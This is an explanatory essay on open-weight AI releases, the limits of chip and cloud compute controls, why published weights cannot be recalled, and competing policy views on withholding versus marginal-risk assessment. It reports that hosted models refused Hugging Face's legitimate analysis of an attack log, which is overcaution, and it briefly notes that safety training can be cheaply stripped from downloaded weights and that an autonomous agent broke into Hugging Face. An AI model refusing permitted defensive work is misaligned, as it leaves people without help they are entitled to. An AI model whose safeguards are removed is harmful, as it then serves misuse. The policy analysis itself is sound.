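# Openly released model weights and the limits of compute control

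## What an open-weight release is and where compute control stops

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and with the right software they are enough to run it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China publish weights, as do Meta and OpenAI in the United States, though OpenAI only for some models. A hosted (or closed) model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls. Users send it requests and get answers, and the developer can change or withdraw that access at any time.

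Controlling computing hardware is one of the main ways governments have tried to steer advanced AI. Compute control means any rule that acts through chips, data centers or cloud services, such as export licenses for chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and legal duties that begin when a training run passes a certain size. These rules apply to things that customs officers can hold at a border or auditors can count in a building. A published set of weights is a file, and compute controls can do much less once it is public, though how much less is disputed.

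### Weights, training and inference

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, the model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, says that pre-training, the first and largest stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

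The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, to shape its behavior or add abilities. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Post-training costs much less than the earlier training, so outsiders who have the weights can also do it, and can undo the developer's post-training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

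Inference is the running of the finished model. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

- training: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations
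- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10³ = 8 × 10¹⁴ operations

The training run therefore takes as much arithmetic as 45 billion such answers. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which raises inference compute, sometimes by a lot. But the training run only has to be done once, and anyone who downloads the model can use it without repeating that computation.

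"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues place release options on a scale, from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and then to weights, data and code together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important line where weights become downloadable. Before that point, a developer can still update filters, cut off a user or shut the system down.

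### From the chip to the download

A developer first needs chips, and since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. The policy has both tightened and loosened since then. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, and capped shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers. Control also weakens after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export rules assume someone can verify who uses a chip, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power elsewhere. The rules provide no means of doing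 these things.

Renting computing power is the obvious way around chip controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make cloud providers check their customers, much as banks must under money-laundering law. US rules now do part of this. The January conditions, as printed in the Federal Register, require the chips' recipient to screen for unauthorized remote users. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required licenses for chips bound for overseas data centers that remotely supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

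The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations, added up over a data center or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so around 760 H100s reach the threshold. This threshold fits the stated purpose of hindering the training of advanced models.

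Compute controls can also apply to the training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. The 400-billion-weight model above would cross that threshold. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. None of the regimes Ansari compares imposes duties on inference. Ansari also cites four ways around a training threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, or spending more on inference. The first three start from existing weights, so every strong open release makes them easier for everyone else.

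Training-compute thresholds matter mainly before release for a developer who plans to publish a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.AI, notes that the code of practice under the EU AI Act expects developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to run evaluations and adversarial tests. A rule triggered by compute can therefore still affect a particular model through its developer.

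The developer then uploads the file to a repository such as Hugging Face. No chip changes hands and no training run takes place, so compute control has nothing to act on. A government could try to control the weights directly, and the United States briefly had such a rule. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* announced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, which did not extend to published weights. The bureau never enforced the control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

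Copying released weights requires only bandwidth and disk space. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 810 gigabytes in its original 16-bit form and 405 gigabytes in a compressed 8-bit form. Either version fits on a portable hard drive.

Running a downloaded model requires hardware, so some compute control is still possible. A cloud provider that checks its customers can refuse one who wants to run such a model. But existing rules target the quantities of hardware used for training. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the same Llama model runs on eight to twelve H100s, and an overseas data center that rents a dozen to Chinese customers is far below the November threshold. Someone who already owns suitable machines does not have to pass any provider's check.

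Once a model's weights are published, the file still works if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its mind or comes under sanctions. Hospitals and firms with sensitive data value this independence, since they can run the model on their own machines and nobody can swap it for another version. The published model also no longer depends on the compute that trained it. A chip ban that begins the day after a release can slow the developer's next model and may limit how many copies of the released one run, but it cannot undo the training.

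### Why nobody can recall published weights

Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. It sees no requests, so it cannot notice that one user is assembling an attack piece by piece, and it has no accounts to ban. A host can fix a flaw for all users at once, but nobody has to install a corrected version of downloaded weights. Identifying marks hidden in the weights may help trace a copy, though Tse and colleagues concede that users can defeat them with some effort.

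Losing the ability to withdraw a model matters most for the rest of the argument. Bengio and colleagues state that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". They add that when Hugging Face or GitHub deletes a model, many casual users will not find another copy, but motivated people will if anyone has stored the file or hosted it elsewhere.

Model weights can stay available after their developer or host removes them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded it and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned more than 5,000 image models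 made to reproduce the likeness of real people. It had announced the ban in advance, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized over the chat service Discord to archive the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The Hugging Face account "backups" preemptively stores copies of other developers' releases, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 685 billion weights.

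A developer can also release weights without using a repository. In its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent. BitTorrent has each downloader pass pieces of the file on to others, so there is no central server to switch off.

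Recall fails for popular models in particular because only one copy has to survive. Suppose 1,000 people download a model and each independently has a 1 percent chance of keeping a copy. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten downloaders, it is about 90 percent. Assuming independence overstates the odds of survival, since a new law or a scare could make many people delete at once, but one person who keeps a copy can still share it again. GitHub told NTIA that most things posted online stay obscure by default, and that platforms largely determine what becomes widely available. A quick takedown of a little-known model can therefore work, but it is hard to see how one could work for a frontier release that thousands of people are waiting for.

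But NTIA added that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can receive takedown requests. Tse and colleagues likewise call hosting platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining points of control. In their framework, these controls are weak because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for unskilled people to download, and because restrictions on the original model do not reliably carry over to altered versions.

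### A floor that rises, and what persists

Because copies survive, successive releases add up in one direction. The public capability floor is the highest capability, on a stated measure, that openly downloadable weights provide at a given date. If s(m) is the score of model m on some test, the floor at time t is

F(t) = the largest s(m) among all models published by time t.

The floor is a running maximum. If it is at 50, releasing a model that scores 47 leaves it there, however many people download the model, while releasing one that scores 58 raises it to 58. If the developer deletes the file a week later, the floor stays at 58. It can also rise without a new release if someone later gets better performance from old weights. Hosted access, by contrast, can be withdrawn. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled hosted models after a US government letter that, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*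 (2026), required a license before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models.

Each measure has its own floor, so a release can raise the floor for programming without changing the floor for biology. The definition deliberately leaves out who has the machines or the skill to reach that score, and how much harm the score implies.

The statement that "open release is irreversible" usually combines three claims: that copies persist, that capability persists, and that danger persists. Only the first follows from copying alone, and for any widely downloaded model the evidence for it is about as strong as such evidence can be.

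Whether people keep a capability after a release also depends on their hardware and skill. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from accessibility: a component can be free to download but still out of reach for people who cannot afford the chips or do not know how to set them up. Given the same software and machines, the weights will score the same on the same test next year. But a particular group may be able to do less with them if chips become scarce or cloud providers refuse to serve it, or more if hardware gets cheaper. The claim that a release permanently gives everyone a capability is therefore partly a forecast about hardware.

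How dangerous a model is also depends on the world it is released into. A model that can find a certain kind of flaw in a widely used program is much less of a threat once everybody has installed the fix. Tse and colleagues account for this when they set risk thresholds, so the same capability can fall above or below a threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time of release. Bengio and colleagues give examples of resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups to restore systems after a cyberattack, but they report little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harm. It would therefore be rash to assume that the danger will fade predictably. It can also grow, because small additions of risk from successive releases may add up to a large one even if each looked acceptable by itself.

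### Four views

Most parties to the debate accept that copies of released weights persist, but they disagree about capability and danger. One view is that developers should never publish dangerous weights, since no later measure can undo the mistake. Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models off public download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends withholding or restricting models that carry a credible threat of misuse. A second view is that each release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. NTIA took this approach in 2024. A third is that chips remain a limit, because weights are of little use to people who cannot run them at scale or train them further. A fourth is that capabilities are certain to spread, and that the months between a hosted model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching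 it should be used to prepare defences.

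## The view that dangerous weights should never be published

Most people who would keep dangerous weights private do not mean "never" quite literally. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an early statement of the view, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly "at least initially", but may become safe to release as society's defences improve. They did not claim that any model of 2023 was already too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is stricter and would have developers publish only what they can publish safely. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. All three put the burden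 of proof on the developer who wants to publish.

### The argument from irreversibility

The argument has four steps:

1. Some models will let many people do severe damage, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.
2. Before release, a developer cannot be sure whether its model is one of them.
3. If the developer wrongly holds back a harmless model, it can publish the weights later. If it wrongly publishes a harmful one, nobody can recall the copies.
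4. So while the developer is still learning about the model, holding back is worth more than its immediate payoff, because it leaves both choices open. Economists call this extra worth option value.

The evidence for the second step is mostly about safeguards. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and according to The Next Web the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. But when an open-weight model refuses on the day of release, that gives limited reassurance, because anyone who runs the weights can get around the refusals, as the US standards agency NIST notes in its own evaluation of GLM-5.2. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation covers only the exact model tested, not the altered versions that others make from it.

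Developers can test for some of this. Before Thinking Machines published its Inkling models, it trained variants to comply with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous capabilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the variants offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models gave. Such a test reduces the uncertainty a good deal but cannot remove it, because it measures what one team could get out of the model in a limited time, and others may get more later.

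On the third step, Mcmurchie (2026) adds in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that some dangers do not fade with time, and that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could be as deadly in 2035 as on the day of its release.

### When waiting beats releasing

An example with invented numbers shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a model will be in use for 30 months before it is obsolete. There is a 90 percent chance that it is harmless, in which case publishing it brings society a benefit of 100, and a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case publishing it does society 500 in harm. Either effect is spread evenly over the 30 months. A three-month test will reveal whether the model is harmful. If it is harmless, waiting for the result gives up a tenth of the benefit, or 10.

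| Choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0 | 81 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now has a positive expected payoff, so a developer who compared it only with never publishing would publish, even though waiting has about twice the expected payoff of publishing now.

Suppose the developer could recall the weights. It could publish at once, run the test meanwhile, and withdraw the model after three months if it turned out harmful, by which time it would have caused a tenth of the damage. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than waiting. So for the same model, odds and test, the developer should test before publishing only if it cannot recall the model. This is also why people who hold this view worry much less about hosted models.

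Waiting does not always win. It saves 500 if the model is harmful and costs 10 if it is harmless, so with a perfect test it pays when

500p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 10/510, or about 2 percent,

where p is the chance that the model is harmful. At 1 percent, publishing now is worth 94 and waiting 89.1.

Real tests also make mistakes. If this one catches 60 percent of harmful models and wrongly fails 10 percent of harmless ones, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 450 = 54.9, still better than 40. At that false-alarm rate, the test has to catch at least 27 percent of harmful models to justify the delay. If it passes every model, waiting is worth only 36, because the developer loses three months and learns nothing.

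Option value therefore supports delaying publication only while the developer is still learning something. A lasting ban needs a different reason, which is that publishing is still expected to do more harm than good after the test. In the example, a model that fails the imperfect test has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, and publishing it would have an expected payoff of −126. The developer should withhold it until new evidence or better defences change these figures, which is close to what Seger and colleagues recommend.

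### What would replace open download

Toh and Jain propose the most detailed scheme, which sorts systems into three tiers. Models for learning are deliberately limited in capability, and anyone can download them. Models for research and development require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier models are available only to vetted organizations, through hosted services or access agreements under which the provider logs use and can revoke access.

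Evaluators rate each system on its capability, autonomy, domain, and declared use and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. A fairly modest model could therefore be placed in the top tier if it can acquire resources or start other agents without human approval. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers because nobody verifies a developer's own rating.

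Other proposals would still give the weights to some outsiders. *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting credentialed researchers download them, a system modelled on dbGaP and UK Biobank, which release sensitive genetic and health data to approved applicants. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who also wrote the think tank's report, add in the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the developer might release some weights only for approved uses. Seger and colleagues would have developers vet recipients and put a unique fingerprint in each copy.

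The irreversibility argument also applies to verified download, since a single leaked copy would make the model public for good. Each added recipient makes a leak more likely, so the scheme probably works best for small groups and for models somewhat below the most dangerous level.

Hosted research access avoids this problem because the weights stay with the developer. Researchers can experiment on the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without holding the file. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, proposes hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model on their own data while the provider monitors their use and can cut them off. Its plan starts with access for a few vetted defenders, then moves to monitored public access, and then perhaps to releasing the weights. Each stage has to produce evidence that justifies the next, and the company does not promise that every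 model will reach the last one. Thinking Machines publishes weights and wants to continue, which suggests that staged access also appeals to people who support open release.

Hosted access is less useful for some kinds of safety research. Seger and colleagues accept that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs full or nearly full access to the model. Thinking Machines observes that researchers would not have learned how shallow refusal training is if they had been unable to examine open weights directly.

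Parts of these schemes already exist. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them. It had already acknowledged that it could not control their use after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's pause resembles the three-month wait in the example, but two weeks leaves little time to find what a determined group might get out of a model over a year.

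### The costs of delay

A developer that withholds a model can release it later, but sometimes people badly need it in the meantime. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Hugging Face's response in July 2026 after an autonomous agent broke into its systems. Its team wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more.

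Papadatos calls that overstated. In The Next Web's account, he says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Those who favor restriction can also point out that a developer can withhold a model's weights and still let people use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery system that could also design poisons. A few authorized people could run it, and everyone could still have the medicines. If hosted access supplied 70 percent of the benefit in the example above, the loss from three months' delay would fall from 10 to 3, and waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 0.6 percent (setting aside misuse of the hosted service). For emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, Commey suggests giving critical operators a vetted model, which the developer need not publish, to run on their own machines, or adding an emergency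 mode to hosted services for identified responders.

These answers are reasonable for a hospital chain or a national response team, but they work less well for a volunteer who maintains widely used software and is unlikely to be on any list of vetted defenders.

### Concentration of power

If the public cannot download the strongest models, a handful of companies decide who uses them and on what terms. Toh and Jain admit that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands. *Beyond the Binary* goes further, accepting that most of the world might be left without access to some models. The companies also have a conflict of interest. Commey notes that a company gets subscription revenue and usage data by keeping a model hosted, whether or not this makes anyone safer, so it may restrict more than the public interest warrants.

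Seger and colleagues reply that open release distributes less power than people expect. It helps outsiders adapt models and build products on them, but few outsiders have the money, chips and staff to train a frontier model, and the general public gains almost no say over how companies develop AI. Open release can also strengthen the original developer, which can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. If the aim is to share control, Seger and colleagues favor doing so directly, through regulation, citizens' assemblies, or a "golden share" that lets a trust representing the public outvote a company's other shareholders.

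The reply deals better with who builds models than with who can cut off access to them. An organization that depends on a hosted model can lose it suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026, while a downloaded copy keeps working. A citizens' assembly would not have helped those customers, and few AI companies have adopted anything like a golden share.

The irreversibility argument also counts against withholding weights if doing so gives a few firms or governments control that nobody can later take from them. The worked example left out this permanent harm by scoring "never publish" at zero. Commey's mathematical model allows for it and compares permanent control with three other policies: open release with safeguards, open release with minimal restrictions, and early access for selected defenders followed by open release. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent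 control came out best in about 26 percent of cases when its own one-time risks were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in about 13 percent when they were in the highest. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the case for withholding weakens considerably once control carries permanent risks of its own.

### Developers outside the rule

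A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. A strict American or European rule would not cover them. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Within weeks of its eventual release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability and, according to Özcan and colleagues, did not present comparable evaluations.

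Suppose, in the worked example, that a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model in three months regardless. Waiting then prevents only three months of harm and is worth 36, less than the 40 from publishing now. Waiting is worth more if the foreign developer needs longer, and with a perfect test it becomes the better choice once that developer is more than about five and a half months behind. The exact figure means little because the payoffs are invented, but the case for a national ban clearly depends on how soon someone outside the country would publish an equivalent model.

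Toh and Jain concede that some developers will publish anyway and that weights will leak. They claim only that restriction makes frontier models spread less often and makes their spread more expensive, and they call for regulators to coordinate across borders. Özcan and colleagues likewise want shared standards, so that each release no longer depends on one company's judgment.

A better reply is that withholding weights delays some groups more than others. Commey separates well-funded attackers, who can steal a model, copy its abilities or find a foreign equivalent, from opportunists, who use whatever is free and easy. On Commey's illustrative figures, well-funded attackers would find an adequate substitute after about a year on average and ordinary defenders after about 17 months, so withholding would set back the defenders more. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the new capability,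 and open release gives them nearly all of it. In the quarter of Commey's cases where opportunistic misuse was most damaging, permanent control was the best policy 38 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent in the quarter where it was least damaging. The view is therefore strongest for a model that would let many unskilled people do serious harm and that nobody else is about to publish.

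## The view that each release should be judged by what it adds

People who want to judge each release by its marginal risk think every decision should depend on what that release would change. They ask, for example, whether the model would give unskilled people new power to do harm, and whether someone else is about to publish an equally capable model.

The best argument for this view is that withholding a model can only prevent the harm its release would have added. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from a search engine, or from weights that thousands of people already hold, withholding the model leaves that person as dangerous as before and deprives everyone else of its use. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) criticize how AI companies apply the idea, but they grant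 that catastrophes are too rare to supply reliable probabilities, while anyone can run two models on the same test.

OpenAI made such a comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. As Zhang recounts, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well, so the release gave the public almost nothing new on that test. But the best models scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts, so a rule based on absolute capability might have stopped a release that a marginal rule allowed.

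### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modeling in computer security. The paper tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws, and fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that might be. A lone hacker and a government agency have different methods and resources.
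2. **Existing risk.** Ask how bad things are without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. People had long faked sexual images in Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 with older techniques.
3. **Existing defences.** Software companies layer their protections and pay outsiders who report flaws. Social media platforms remove abusive images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
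4. **Added risk.** Look for evidence that open models make things worse. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used one to automate the search for flaws. With images the evidence was plain: people had fine-tuned open models to depict particular individuals, and non-experts could then use the results.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how well society can respond to the added risk. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but websites can take down the versions tailored for abuse.
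6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the verdict depends on. For software flaws, it depends on defenders keeping better access to good tools and actually using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the software case and considerable risk in the image case. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not explain the difference. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. These gaps do not show that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the gaps did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to demonstrate added risk.

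The conclusion about software is now outdated, a possibility the sixth step allowed for. By 2026 Axios had described a Chinese open-weight model as nearly as good at hacking as the leading hosted models, so anyone repeating the assessment now would have to redo it from the fourth step on.

The procedure does not produce a decision. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it cannot weigh added risk against added benefit or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also depends on evaluators comparing models with existing tools, and Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. They add that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, since users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections.

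### NTIA's decision in 2024

The US government adopted this approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

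By that standard, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, track how long open models took to match closed ones, and keep the ability to restrict future releases. It judged that no model available in 2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public sources on the internet.

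NTIA recognized that the main weakness of its plan was that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. It proposed watching the leading closed models for early warning, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make distributing another one wise. This is hard to reconcile with the third comparison, under which releasing a system as dangerous as existing ones adds no danger.

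### Benefits, and who is counting them

A full assessment also has to count the benefits a release would add. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter signed by more than 200 companies and organizations in July 2026, argues that open weights create competition among model developers and also among cloud providers, chipmakers and application builders. It says customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their own needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. It adds that they can use cheap specialized models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems, and that defenders get tools comparable to those of attackers. The letter concedes that open weights carry real risks, but it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and opposes premature restrictions.

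Many of the letter's signatories would profit from such a policy. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run downloaded models, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Hugging Face and Together AI host models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz signed too, as did dozens of software companies that would pay less for AI. The letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which helps developers catch up with the leaders. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their own hosted models, also signed, but Anthropic did not. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but so many signatures are weak evidence that the risks are low, because other people would bear most of the harm from misuse.

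Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also describes some technical benefits. A self-driving car or rescue drone cannot always wait tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data center, and a local model keeps working when the connection fails. The commentary warns that a market with only a few closed providers invites regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to keep out newcomers. Closed models' safeguards can also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found during the July break-in.

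Researchers benefit from open weights because a downloaded model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of hosted models regularly retire them, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. They are more cautious than the industry letter about some other benefits. Researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their origin need the training data as well as the weights. Open developers generally do not see how people use their models, so they may improve them more slowly. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

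Supporters of this view should count benefits as strictly as they count risks, as NTIA did when it applied its three comparisons to both. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines already has privacy and independence, so the next release gives it only better performance. The argument about cars and drones supports releasing models small enough to run in them, which few people want to restrict. Much of the value described in the industry letter comes from having good open models at all, which is a weak reason to release a particular model that looks dangerous. Competition is harder to judge this way because it depends on a steady supply of new releases, and an assessor who looks at one release at a time could miss that.

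### How much evidence it should take to block a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, would set the bar very high. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Buytaert argues that a government should have clear evidence of two things before it blocks a release:

- The release would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use.
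- Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and would not just move access to another country or another distribution channel.

"Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

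The threshold is this high because other people can still prevent harm after a release. Companies that build a model into a product decide which data and tools it can reach and which actions need human approval. Websites that distribute weights can check where files came from, and the law can punish deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where manufacturers must meet standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licenses.

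The comparison works well for accidents in commercial products, but less well for an attacker who downloads the weights, builds a private system and gives it every permission. Buytaert allows for this by accepting a block when the other layers could not prevent a serious danger in time. The remaining dispute is over the burden of proof. In the previous section's worked example, a 10 percent chance of harm, which is far from clear evidence, was enough to make waiting for a test better than publishing at once.

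But Buytaert's conditions apply to a government that blocks a release, and a short mandatory test is a milder step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and according to Buytaert denies wanting to ban open weights. Someone could consistently accept both mandatory testing and a high bar for a ban.

### The baseline moves with every release

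The main objection to marginal assessment is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten releases follow one another and each adds 10 percent to the risk that exists when it appears. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase. After the tenth, the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times what it was at the start.

If each release adds 10 percent to the existing risk, the total passes double the original level at the eighth release. The increases also grow, from 0.10 of the original risk at the first release to 0.24 at the tenth, although both count as "10 percent". A single release that multiplied the risk by 2.6 would struggle to pass any assessment, but ten small ones can produce the same total without anyone refusing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this accumulation, and Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" dynamic.

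Risk can accumulate across releases without anyone having made a mistake. If each of ten releases brings more benefit than added harm, so do all ten together. Assessors go wrong when they ask only whether the added risk is small, and not whether the benefit justifies it. They can also go wrong through poor measurement, because a test that cannot reliably detect a 10 percent difference can show "no significant increase" ten times in a row.

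One reply is to fix the baseline at a date, so that the accumulated rise stays visible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the comparison could be, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed baseline is a poor guide to a single release once equivalent weights are public. A model released in 2030 might look alarming next to those of 2023 and still add no capability beyond the models people can already download.

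Regulators could also set a cumulative limit. If they capped the risk at 1.5 times its starting level, the first four releases in the example would pass and the fifth would fail, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model added the same percentage as each of the others. Someone would also have to track the total risk across countries, because a foreign developer outside the scheme could use up the remaining allowance.

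Williams and colleagues mention in passing that European transport regulators have a stricter rule, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the rule permits no increase in danger, small increases cannot compound. Applied to open weights, though, it would block every release that made dangerous abilities more available, which is close to the view that developers should never publish dangerous weights.

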